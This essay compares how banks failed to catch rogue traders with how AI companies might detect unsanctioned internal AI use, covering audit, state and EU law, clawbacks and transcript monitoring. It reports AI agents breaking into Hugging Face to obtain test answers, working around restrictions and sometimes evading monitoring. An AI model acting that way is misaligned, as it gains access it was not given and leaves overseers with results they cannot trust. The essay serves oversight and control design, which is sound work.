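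*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance. System audits matter most for unsanctioned internal use, because they cover access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. They draw on many ordinary IT auditing skills, and their findings stay valid longer than the results of tests of a model's abilities. How often to audit is harder to decide. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases.

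Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the ability of individual auditors. UBS is an awkward example for supporters of internal audit because its auditors were capable and independent and found relevant weaknesses more than a year before the loss, but still did not prevent it. At a minimum, auditors should test a fix before closing a finding and test it again after a reorganisation.

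Giving auditors access to logs and unreleased models also increases the number of people who could leak them. Gomez and colleagues discuss one compromise, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent outside auditors assess whole companies, with graded levels of assurance. Outsiders are harder for managers to pressure, but a company that pays its own auditor can still hire a different one.

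### California's law on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which also applies if a company breaks its own framework (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A company whose framework promises an owner for every run could therefore be fined for failing to assign one.

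California's first AI safety law will catch very little of the unsanctioned use that companies have disclosed so far. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, but most kinds of incident that qualify involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also qualifies, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

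The deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident. A developer that takes 72 days to notice one, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, would not miss the deadline. A company with poor monitoring may therefore have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused of wrongdoing. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A similar definition would have excluded the currency trader who raised the alarm at NAB. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower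 law.

Late changes weakened the bill. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, and turned risk assessments of internal use into confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports objections to the narrower protection. Excluding contractors is a serious gap, since about 50,000 of them used Anthropic's models without the biology filters. Confidentiality is easier to defend, because a public account of how a company monitors its agents could help people evade the monitoring.

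Supporters see the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that because companies have much of the expertise, the state should let them design their own safeguards and then check their claims. It accepts that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

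California may soon go further. In November 2026 the state recommended compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These are recommendations, but the governor has already signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

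### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and exempts the reports from public records law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law. The shorter deadline should help the state respond faster, but the law's list of incidents also concentrates on death, injury and catastrophe.

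The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring internal audit. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for checking whether they manage severe risks adequately, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies decide who does the checking.

The main dispute in Europe is whether the AI Act covers internal tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue this exempts the 2026 hacking tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Regulators could argue that a test stops being laboratory research once its agents break into another company's systems, and the developers could reply that they had planned only a simulation.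 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may settle the question.

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, including proposals, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. Companies and regulators could argue over that reading for years. California avoided the problem by defining deployment as release to third parties and regulating internal use separately.

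### Government evaluators inside laboratories

The United States has no comparable federal law. A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for evaluators inside AI labs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's wider plan as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

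Resident evaluators could look at logs and talk to staff without waiting for the company to report an incident, but they would still depend on the access they were given. A US bank regulator had examiners working inside JPMorgan in 2012, but the Senate subcommittee found that the bank had omitted important information about its Chief Investment Office's trades from its reports to them. A law that places evaluators inside a company should therefore also give them direct access to the run register, the usage meters and the original logs.

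## Unexplained success and the incentive to accept it

People responsible for spotting trouble mostly look for losses, mismatched records and complaints. An unusually good result produces none of these, and everyone who shares in it has a reason not to question it. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after the group had set aside the same amount for bonuses. Leeson's hidden losses that year were £185 million. If the rest of the accounts were accurate, the group had made only about £19 million before bonuses, so questioning Leeson's profits also meant questioning the bonuses.

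A loss usually gets explained because somebody has to pay for it. A large profit from supposedly low-risk work needs explaining just as much, because the trader may be taking risks that nobody approved.

### Profits too large for the work

Managers at three of the banks saw results of this kind and asked too little about them.

| Bank | Result that managers saw | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
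| Barings | At one point, Leeson's arbitrage brought in over 60% of worldwide derivatives revenue | He was losing money |
| Société Générale | Kerviel declared €25 million from proprietary trading in 2007 | His legitimate strategy explained about €3 million |
| UBS | Adoboli's desk had revenue of $9 million in all of 2010, then $21 million and $52 million in the first two quarters of 2011 | The desk's end-of-day positions could not explain the rise in profit |

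Someone at Barings described Leeson as "a turbo arbitrageur", a remark The Independent quoted from the official inquiry. The inquiry confirmed that he never made money from his trading in Singapore, though he kept reporting profits.

Kerviel declared a profit of €43 million for 2007, six times as much as in 2006. Of this, €18 million came from business connected to clients and €25 million from proprietary trading, meaning trading for the bank's own profit. Société Générale's inspectors attributed the unexplained €22 million of proprietary profit to unauthorised bets, but could not separate the bets he closed within the day from those he hid overnight. He also included about €39 million of his hidden €1.5 billion gain in the declared figures, where most of it offset losses on unauthorised share bets.

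The UBS desk earned an average of $2.25 million a quarter in 2010 and 23 times that in the second quarter of 2011. Managers expected some growth, because the desk had joined a new division and received higher limits. But revenue grew several times more than the limits did, according to the FCA notice. The desk's managers did not ask where the money came from, and Product Control did not ask for a detailed explanation.

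These figures are not equally strong evidence. Some part of every business earns the most, so Barings' 60% was alarming mainly because the work was supposed to carry little risk. The UBS figures show rapid growth, which can be legitimate. According to FINMA, Adoboli was also distorting the desk's records with false trades and a scheme for smoothing profits and losses that he called the "umbrella". Only the Société Générale figures compare a declared profit with what the approved work earned, and the inspectors made that comparison after the fraud had come to light.

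### Can the approved work produce this result?

Each bank could have made a rough version of the comparison earlier by multiplying the amount of approved work by what such work normally earns.

Kerviel's approved strategy involved turbo warrants sold by other banks. These warrants gain value when an index rises but expire if it falls to a set level. His desk bought warrants it considered mispriced and sold futures as a hedge. If the market opened low enough the next morning for a warrant to expire, the desk could buy back the futures at a profit.

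The inspectors calculated that the desk had needed €916 million of futures for this strategy between July and December 2007 and had earned about 0.6% on them, or €5.5 million, shared between Kerviel and another trader. At the same margin, Kerviel would have needed about €4.2 billion of futures to earn €25 million, more than four times what the two had used. The warrant purchases were in the trading system, so a manager could have seen that the volume was too small to earn €25 million without finding any fictitious trades.

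Comparing Kerviel with his colleagues would have been less useful. He ranked 15th for proprietary earnings among the 143 traders in his division, which made him look successful but hardly suspicious. The other traders had different jobs, some of which could legitimately earn far more than his.

At UBS, managers could have compared the desk's profit with its limits. Earning $52 million in a quarter of about 63 trading days takes roughly $825,000 a day. To earn that on a $50 million position, the overnight limit, the desk would have needed the market to move 1.65% in its favour every day. This calculation would have given managers a good reason to ask which clients and trades had produced the money, though it would not have proved misconduct, since the desk also served clients and could trade several times a day.

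Managers at Barings could have made a similar calculation. Suppose the price gap between Singapore and Osaka averaged five points. At ¥500 a point, arbitrage would earn ¥2,500 a contract before costs, so a profit of ¥1 billion would take 400,000 contracts. Managers could have compared that number with Leeson's authorised trades, and asked why competitors who saw the same two prices had left him such a profitable gap.

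The test only covers results that somebody reports. Kerviel declared €43 million in gains and hid about €1.5 billion. If he had declared only €3 million from proprietary trading, he would have passed. But he wanted credit for some of his gains. He asked for a €600,000 bonus for 2007, and his superiors planned to give him €300,000, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris.

### The answers his managers accepted

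According to the same ruling, the manager two levels above Kerviel thought the €25 million figure was large and asked Kerviel's direct manager to analyse it. The direct manager reported no concerns. He later explained that the warrants paid well in volatile markets, that one person often earns half of a team's result, and that Kerviel's intraday trades had also contributed.

These explanations were plausible, but none showed that the approved strategy could earn €25 million. The last one should have worried him, because Kerviel's assignment did not include intraday bets on the market. The bank's inspectors also thought such bets alone were very unlikely to have earned the unexplained €22 million.

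In mid-January 2008 Kerviel's direct manager noticed a surplus of €1.4 billion in the cash balance for Kerviel's trades. He asked Kerviel to lend the money out but did not ask where it had come from. Kerviel later said he took this to mean that his manager knew it was profit. The court did not believe him, but a trader can more easily think his manager knows about a profit if the manager puts the money to use without asking about its source.

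### Small breaches that managers tolerated

Since November 2004, Kerviel and his previous manager had exchanged e-mails about intraday bets, which traders called "spiel", German for "game". These bets were much smaller than his later hidden positions, and he was supposed to close them by evening so that they left no overnight risk. The inspectors found no formal record of how large his manager allowed the bets to be.

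This tolerance made the larger bets harder to recognise. A colleague told the court that Kerviel had used his trading software two or three times to buy or sell 200 or 300 DAX futures. At 2007 prices, each trade was worth roughly €40 million to €60 million. The colleague saw him close positions within hours, and other traders on the desk also assumed that he never held such bets overnight.

The bank had treated one earlier breach more seriously. In 2005 managers found that Kerviel was holding a bet on shares in the insurer Allianz overnight. They warned him that he could lose his job if he did it again. They also sensibly left the €500,000 profit out of his bonus calculation, so he was not paid for the breach. But the warning was only oral, so when his manager left in 2007 there was no formal reprimand for a successor to find. The managers had also missed the fictitious trade that Kerviel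 had used to hide the position. One of them told the court he would have dismissed Kerviel had he known about it.

In October 2007 Kerviel's desk exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million. The risk department traced this to bets he had held overnight on three companies' shares. Kerviel himself confirmed the breach in reply to the department's e-mail, and his direct manager did not investigate.

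FINMA criticised UBS for giving pay rises and bonuses to its trader Adoboli, who had "clearly and repeatedly breached compliance rules", and for accepting him onto a junior management programme. His bonus rose from £95,000 in March 2010 to £250,000 in April 2011, according to a timeline in City A.M.'s *Guilty*. Those payments came before the four limit breaches of summer 2011, so they cannot have been a reward for the $200 million position on which his manager congratulated him. But he may still have learned from them that breaking rules did not hurt his career.

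### What the traders said in their defence

Kerviel argued that his superiors and the control staff knew about his bets and let him continue. He said his positions were visible "in three clicks" in the trading system. His best evidence was an April 2007 e-mail in which a middle-office employee told two of his superiors that certain trades were fictitious. The court accepted that she had meant something harmless. Kerviel had convinced her that the entries corrected a fault in how the software valued expired warrants.

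The court also found that the managers' daily reports showed only net risk and results, both of which he had falsified. His portfolios contained about 100,000 futures trades in 2007, and a bank witness said that finding the false ones took more than three clicks unless one knew what to look for. The judges thought that superiors who knew about a gain of €1.4 billion would hardly have offered him a bonus of €300,000. The bonus offer is strong evidence that they did not know the size of his bets, but weaker evidence that they wanted to know how he made his money.

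Adoboli similarly told the jury that senior managers knew about his actions and encouraged him to take risks, according to the BBC's *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss*. Shirbon (2012) reported in *UBS trader jailed for 7 years in $2.3 bln fraud* that Adoboli admitted exceeding his limits and booking fictitious trades, but said he had done so to make profits for UBS and in line with its culture.

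In *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* (Keith, 2012), the judge partly agreed about Adoboli's motive. He accepted that Adoboli had started out mainly to increase the bank's profits, and that his bonus and promotion were secondary. He suspected that the jury had acquitted Adoboli of false accounting only because it was not sure he had booked the false trades mainly for his own financial gain.

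Keith still sentenced Adoboli to seven years in prison. One of the two fraud convictions covered an earlier period when his trading had caused no provable loss, and Keith gave him four years for that, to run at the same time. An unauthorised bet could therefore be criminal even if it cost the bank nothing. The verdict does not settle how far managers had encouraged him, and the British regulator separately found that they had not actively discouraged or penalised risk-taking on the desk.

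### Why Kerviel's damages fell to €1 million

A French court sentenced Kerviel to five years, three of them to be served in prison, and ordered him to repay the bank's entire €4.9 billion loss. In March 2014 France's highest court upheld his conviction but overturned the damages, as JURIST's *France top court jails ‘rogue trader’ Kerviel, overturns fine* (2014) reported. Until then, French criminal courts could not reduce a victim's compensation for a deliberate property offence, even if the victim's own faults had contributed to the loss. The court abandoned that rule, according to La Semaine Juridique's *Faute contre fraude* (2016), and sent the damages question to an appeal court in Versailles.

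In September 2016 the Versailles court put the loss at the same €4.9 billion but ordered Kerviel to pay only €1 million. It held that the bank's faults had played "a major and decisive role", according to Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank*. In a passage that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted, the court blamed management choices that favoured risk-taking for the sake of profit. The banking regulator had already reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million.

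Societe Generale welcomed the judgment and called the €1 million realistic given what Kerviel could pay, so the sum does not measure his share of the blame.

In June 2016 an employment tribunal awarded Kerviel about €455,000 for unfair dismissal, Mediapart reported, but a Paris appeal court reversed the award in 2018. The Cour de cassation (2021) upheld the reversal, holding that the bank had not known about the bets and that serious failings in its controls did not make Kerviel's misconduct less serious. A firm that did not know about a breach can therefore be entitled to dismiss the person responsible, even if it shares the blame for the damage.

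### When an AI team does too well

An AI company can ask the same question about a team's output. Suppose a research team has approval to use 10,000 accelerator-hours in a month and reports 60 finished experiments. Similar experiments usually take 400 accelerator-hours each, so the team would normally have needed 24,000. It may have found a better method or reused old results. It may also have borrowed another team's account, or its agents may have found computing power outside the company. In that last case the company's meters would show nothing unusual, so the surprising output might be the only clue.

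A reviewer can ask the team to repeat one experiment using only its approved tools and computing power. If the repeat succeeds in about 170 hours, the company has found a method that other teams should copy. The check is easier to ask for because an honest team gets credit for its improvement.

Legitimate gains are common in AI research, since a new model can speed up a slow task. Figures for expected performance therefore need frequent updating, preferably by someone outside the team. A reviewer who relies on last year's figures will suspect every team that has adopted a better tool.

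Test scores need the same scrutiny. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. If an agent finds the answers and nobody checks how, the company may see only a better score. When a model suddenly solves tasks that no earlier model could, somebody should check how it solved them before anyone announces the result.

Competition makes that harder. A team lead who has to release a model on Friday, a week after a rival published a higher score, has little reason to delay it by questioning a good result. But this is an inference from how banks behaved, and none of the AI incidents described above shows a manager knowingly accepting an unauthorised shortcut because it worked. However, Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments shows that output can outgrow review without anyone intending it.

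Small shortcuts deserve attention before they become normal. Suppose an engineer uses a colleague's credentials to finish a demonstration on time, and her manager praises her in front of the team. Unless the manager also records the breach, the team learns that deadlines matter more than permissions.

### Reviewing 45 times as much code

According to an Anthropic securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This use is approved and the figures do not suggest misconduct, which shows why a company cannot treat high output by itself as a warning sign.

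They also make it unlikely that people still read code as closely as before. Suppose a reviewer in 2024 needed 20 minutes to read a colleague's daily code. Reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 15 hours. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing, but even a full eight-hour day of reading would cover only about half of the code. Some of the extra code may be repetitive or need little attention, so the shortage of review time could be smaller.

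Reading a fixed sample each week will not keep up either. If a reviewer reads 200 of 1,000 changes, a single harmful change has a 20% chance of being in the sample. If there are 45,000 changes and the sample stays at 200, the chance falls to 0.4%. People should therefore concentrate on the changes that could do the most harm, such as those affecting permissions, logging and network access.

AI reviewers can read the rest, but two recent studies suggest caution about relying on their judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Both studies tested judgements about research,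 which may be harder than finding faults in code. Still, a company whose models write most of its code should measure how many known faults its reviewing models catch, and merge high-risk changes more slowly when that number drops.

### Taking back pay

A clawback lets an employer recover pay after discovering a problem. After Adoboli's fraud, UBS took back bonuses and withheld half of the deferred pay of staff involved in the events behind its breach of the rules, for a total of more than £34 million. That was a small fraction of the $2.3 billion loss, so a clawback is useful mainly if people know about it beforehand and change their behaviour.

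An AI company could withhold part of any bonus tied to a release or test score for a year, and pay it once someone outside the team has confirmed that the result came from approved work. The policy should also cover managers, who otherwise gain from a team's success without having to ask how it happened. It should not punish people for honest mistakes or failed experiments, or researchers will avoid difficult projects.

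Clawback also gives people a reason to keep quiet about problems they discover late. Suppose a team lead receives a $50,000 bonus and then finds that an agent reached the team's target with data nobody had approved. If she reports it, she loses the whole bonus. If she says nothing, there is a 30% chance that somebody else will find out and the company will take the money back, so silence costs her $15,000 on average.

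### Credit for reporting one's own breach

The company can change that calculation by letting people who report promptly keep most of their bonus. If the team lead keeps 80% of hers, reporting costs her $10,000, which is less than she can expect to lose by staying silent. Many people would report the problem even if it meant losing the full $50,000, but the company should not make them give it up.

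Credit should depend on reporting the full facts before anyone else raises the problem. Kerviel would have earned none, because he admitted his hidden profit only on 18 January 2008, when his superiors were already discovering that the trades behind it were false. People who deliberately conceal what they did should also lose most of the credit. Otherwise they could break a rule, wait to see whether it worked, and confess only if someone seemed likely to notice.

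The FSA gave UBS some credit for reporting the fraud promptly and co-operating, but weighed this against other factors, including an earlier fine for poor supervision, and left the penalty unchanged at that stage. A company that wants its staff to come forward should tell them in advance how much a report will help them.

### Protecting colleagues who report

Colleagues may notice a shortcut long before a manager does. Whistleblower laws protect some of them from retaliation, but they also need to know what counts as a breach. The traders who watched Kerviel place intraday bets believed his managers accepted it, so they had little reason to report him. An AI company should let staff read its exceptions register, so an engineer who sees a colleague's agent using an unfamiliar account can check whether anyone approved it.

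The company should also protect the pay of employees who report concerns. If a report cancels a team's bonus, the person who made it loses money too and may face angry colleagues. The company can pay an honest reporter the bonus they would have received, even if the concern turns out to be mistaken. It should keep the reporter's name from the team where possible. The investigator should be someone whose bonus does not depend on the result.

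## Did the remedies work in banks, and do they carry over to AI?

Within months of Kerviel's fraud, regulators recommended many of the controls described so far to banks, but UBS still lost $2.3 billion three years later. An AI company that wants to copy these controls should first ask how well they worked.

### What regulators told banks in 2008 and 2010

Société Générale announced its loss on 24 January 2008. Over the next few weeks, supervisors spoke to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London, according to an FSA press release (2008). On 11 March the regulator published its advice in issue 25 of its newsletter, Market Watch.

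Much of the advice addressed something Kerviel had done. *Rogue Trader Risk* (2008), a post on a compliance blog, lists the main points. Banks should tell senior managers about any trader with many cancelled or amended orders. They should get confirmations and valuations from outside firms without going through the front office, and encourage or require traders to take two consecutive weeks of leave. They should check whether front-office staff are logging in on back-office computers. If several departments each have a minor concern about the same trader, a "yellow" flag, the bank should combine them into a "red" one. The FSA also asked banks to look at large profits or losses on the first day of a trade, according to Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*. Kerviel's purchase of Solarworld shares at €63 and sale at €53 would have produced such a loss.

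Issue 29 followed on 30 October, as the law firm Katten (2008) reported. The FSA had found on its visits that banks were improving controls on compulsory leave, computer access and cancelled trades where they had identified possible gaps themselves. According to the Risk.net article *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*, the FSA now suggested that banks investigate large differences between margin calls and changes in the value of a trader's positions, replace month-end checks with daily ones, and consider regular fraud tests. Checking provisions daily would have made Kerviel's much harder to hide, because he removed them before each month-end.

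The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a forerunner of the European Banking Authority, published its *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* (2010) on 12 October 2010. The guidelines contain 17 principles on governance, internal controls and reporting. Banks had to set limits for each trader, record traders' voices and set up alerts for breaches, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010).

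CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) describes how the draft changed after some banks found it too prescriptive. CEBS no longer asked banks to "guarantee" the segregation of duties, only to "provide for" it, because nobody can be certain of it. Where national law made two weeks' compulsory leave difficult, banks could instead use a "desk holiday", during which the employee has no access to front-office systems.

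All of this was guidance, and the European deadline of 30 June 2011 was for national supervisors, who still had to put the principles into practice. Adoboli's largest losses came that same summer, too soon for UBS to be a good test of the European guidelines. The bank had studied the British advice three years earlier, so it is a much better test of that.

### UBS's reviews of 2008 and 2010

The FSA's notice on UBS, which the FCA now publishes, describes two reviews by the bank's operational risk staff. In July 2008 they examined how unauthorised trading could cause a large loss, taking Market Watch 25 into account. They concluded that UBS could not prevent such trading entirely, but found no weakness that a rogue trader could systematically exploit over a long period, only four smaller problems. The FSA was satisfied with the bank's plans to fix its weaknesses, and operational risk staff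 checked on progress in December 2010.

| Concern in July 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | What happened in summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | New alert software had improved this | The futures report did not work until 26 August |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | The same software had helped | The report on fund trades went to a former supervisor |
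| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with it | Junior staff accepted Adoboli's explanations |
| The exchange-traded funds business was complex and might need its own review | No review needed, because a recent internal audit had covered the desk | Adoboli lost $2.3 billion on this desk |

Adoboli had started hiding unauthorised trades in December 2008, five months after the first review. He had been doing it for two years when UBS decided in December 2010 that his desk needed no special review. The amounts were much smaller at that point, and a review might have missed them. But the 2008 reviewers had identified the right business, and UBS dropped their suggestion because of an audit with a different purpose.

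The follow-up also seems to have relied heavily on checking whether UBS had taken the promised steps. The bank had installed the software and trained the staff, but neither step showed that supervisors read the alerts or that staff had become more willing to question a trader. In June 2010, internal auditors had found that the compliance department was not monitoring how supervisors used the software to deal with irregular alerts. A more useful follow-up would have counted how often control staff rejected a trader's explanation before and after the training. If the count was zero both times, the training had probably changed very little.

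### Twenty months at Macquarie

Between June 2020 and February 2022, a relatively junior trader at Macquarie's London branch recorded 426 fictitious trades to hide his losses on metals and other bulk commodities. He entered them as exchange trades, although the exchange had no record of them. Macquarie compared its trades with exchange data every day, so it should have noticed the first one within about a day.

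However, the comparison left out trades with a clearing date in the future, and the trader kept moving the date forward. Every change left a record, and between June 2020 and December 2021 he was responsible for 9,269 of his desk's 13,311 cancelled, amended or backdated entries (70%). But the weekly summary of such changes left out exchange-cleared futures until May 2021. After that, the software automatically marked changes to these futures as explained, because staff wrongly believed the daily comparison already covered them all.

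The FCA found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Product control investigated backdated trades only if they changed the day's profit or loss by more than $50,000. Its staff told the trader about this threshold, and he used offsetting false trades to stay below it. Checking a few smaller differences at random would have made the threshold less useful to him. He also gave the team that valued his positions 46 falsified price quotes, 63% of all the quotes he provided. Twelve years earlier, the FSA had advised banks to get valuations directly from outside sources.

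Macquarie had received more specific warnings too. Two outside reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, found problems with its controls against unauthorised trading, and its internal auditors reported related problems in February. The first fictitious trade came that June. The bank had set up a programme called Project Papa to improve these controls, but gave it few dedicated staff and no clear overall plan. Internal audit did not formally examine the project until September 2021, and reported in January 2022, a month before the bank discovered the fraud. The FCA thought Macquarie would probably have caught the trader much earlier if it had carried out the recommendations.

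Staff also missed chances to catch him that had nothing to do with the project. In July 2020 they noticed and discussed several of his trades that had no matching exchange entry, but did not follow up. By 11 November 2021 at least one employee knew that he was giving trades future clearing dates, yet the trader continued for another three months. Once a routine report showed a limit breach, staff escalated it the same day. The loss was tiny compared with Société Générale's, but so was the business he worked in, so the smaller loss is weak evidence of better controls.

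The industry did not consider the problem solved. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body funded by financial firms, published new guidance on 9 October 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FMSB Statement of Good Practice on Unauthorised Trading Frameworks* (2025). The July draft, FMSB's *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), described comprehensive guidance as still limited and basic standards as uneven across markets. The draft recommended combining warnings about each trader from different departments, much as the FSA had in 2008. Lambert (2025) reported in *FMSB Issues Good Practice Statement on Unauthorised Trading* that the final statement also acknowledged a continuing risk.

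### Frauds that leave no public record

The frauds at UBS and Macquarie show that the 2008 advice did not prevent every large fraud, but not whether it reduced the number. If a clerk phones a counterparty and discovers a false trade the day it is entered, the bank may dismiss the trader without publishing anything. Some frauds also go undiscovered. A trader might hide a loss in March, win the money back in April and delete the false entries. UBS's investigators traced Adoboli's concealment back to 2008 only because his later losses had given them a reason to look.

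Suppose banks faced 20 attempts at rogue trading in the decade before the advice and stopped 14 early, then faced 40 in the next decade and stopped 34. The public would see six scandals in each decade, even though the share of attempts stopped had risen from 70% to 85%.

Tests could provide better evidence. In 2008 the FSA suggested that banks consider regular fraud tests, and the FMSB draft suggests that they simulate unauthorised trading. A bank that plants 20 false trades and finds 17 of them gets a rough detection rate, though only for the tricks its testers thought of. An AI company would learn more about which controls to copy from several banks' test results than from another scandal.

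### Earlier comparisons with rogue traders and insiders

McCallum has already applied these lessons to AI in an essay reprinted by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. The essay argues that AI agents and rogue traders pose similar threats to their employers, and calls the danger the "Rogue Operator Threat". Companies will probably give agents broad powers and too little oversight, so errors could build up for a long time. For example, an agent might record sales orders that do not exist, and nobody might notice until an investor checks the books. Such an order closely resembles a fictitious trade, since the supposed customer would deny it if asked.

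McCallum's account of the typical rogue trader fits AI less well. The trader loses money, hides the loss and makes bigger bets to recover it. In many of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026, an agent worked around a restriction during a single task and had no growing loss to hide. A company that watched only for problems that build up slowly would have missed these incidents.

McCallum's remedies also need some adjustment. Requiring human approval for more than ten orders an hour is sensible, but a single order can be worth a million dollars, so the company also needs a cap on value. McCallum also suggests periodically clearing an agent's memory or replacing the agent. This resembles compulsory leave, but a fresh copy of the same model keeps the tendencies it learned in training. Having a different model or a person take over gives the company a more independent check. The company should save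 the old memory first in case it contains evidence.

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* starts from espionage and leaks instead of trading, and covers models that work for the US government and its contractors. Official definitions of insider risk require authorised access and possible harm, and include harm that the insider does not intend, so they do not depend on whether a model has intentions. The same is true of the four tests for unsanctioned use. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", and may not cover models. Companies could check their own policies for the same gap. For example, a rule that employees must not open customer files without approval should also mention the agents they run.

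Apollo recommends adversarial tests before deployment, continuous monitoring, and clear grounds for withdrawing a model's access. These proposals are reasonable, but Apollo goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An employer can test a model on 10,000 simulated working days before deploying it, but can't do the same with a job applicant. Removing a model can be harder than dismissing an employee, however, because thousands of identical copies may still be running after one is shut down. Apollo also cautions that a model that misbehaves in a laboratory test will not necessarily do so in deployment.

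Applying bank controls to AI assumes that unsanctioned use leaves records as trades do, that the known scandals are typical, that companies can afford the controls, and that they want to know about such use.

### Records without a counterparty or a loss

Another firm or an exchange can confirm that a fictitious trade never took place, and the trade often hides a loss that the bank will eventually have to pay in cash. Either the outside record or the loss can expose the fraud even if the bank is not looking for it. McCallum notes that Leeson could no longer hide his losses after the Kobe earthquake moved markets against him.

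Unsanctioned use of a model may have no counterparty and cause no visible loss. Suppose a researcher uses an unreleased model to plan a rival company. No other firm has a matching record, and the employer loses only a few dollars' worth of computing time. The researcher resigns six months later, and the employer never learns how the plan was made. Even Anthropic's January 2026 incident, which involved an outside organisation, went unnoticed in stored transcripts for about seven months.

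This is a weakness in the comparison, and an AI company has to make up for it by searching its records regularly. Its records are much better than a bank's. A trade entry gives a product, a quantity and a price. An agent's transcript can show its instructions, every command it ran, the results and often its written reasoning. If the average transcript takes up half a megabyte, roughly 80,000 words, a million sessions a week produce 26 terabytes a year, which fits on a few large hard drives. If a small model can read each transcript for a cent, reading them all costs $10,000 a week.

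The company can also review old transcripts again when it gets a better reviewing model, so it may catch a run that passed review months earlier. According to MLex, European supervisors told banks in 2010 that they did not need systems for "push-button" audits. An AI company with complete transcripts could come fairly close to having such a system.

Investigators can also replay an agent's decision, as researchers did with Mythos 5. They can add one sentence to its instructions, run it 100 times and count how often it still breaks the rule. Nobody could rerun the events of January 2008 at Société Générale to find out whether a stricter manager would have stopped Kerviel. Replay is less exact if the agent used live websites that have since changed, and it can't show what the person who started the agent intended.

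These advantages apply only if the use happens on systems the company logs. An employee who uses a personal account may leave the company no transcript to read. Agents can also sometimes evade monitoring, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out unsanctioned use.

### Lessons from the banks that failed

The inquiries studied banks whose controls had failed, and other banks may have had the same weaknesses without any fraud. If 80% of banks had ignored cancelled trades in 2007, the fact that Société Générale did so would do little to explain why the fraud happened there. The FSA's visits in 2008 suggest that some of these gaps were common. Société Générale's other traders worked under much the same controls as Kerviel, but the bank's search found no similar fraud among them.

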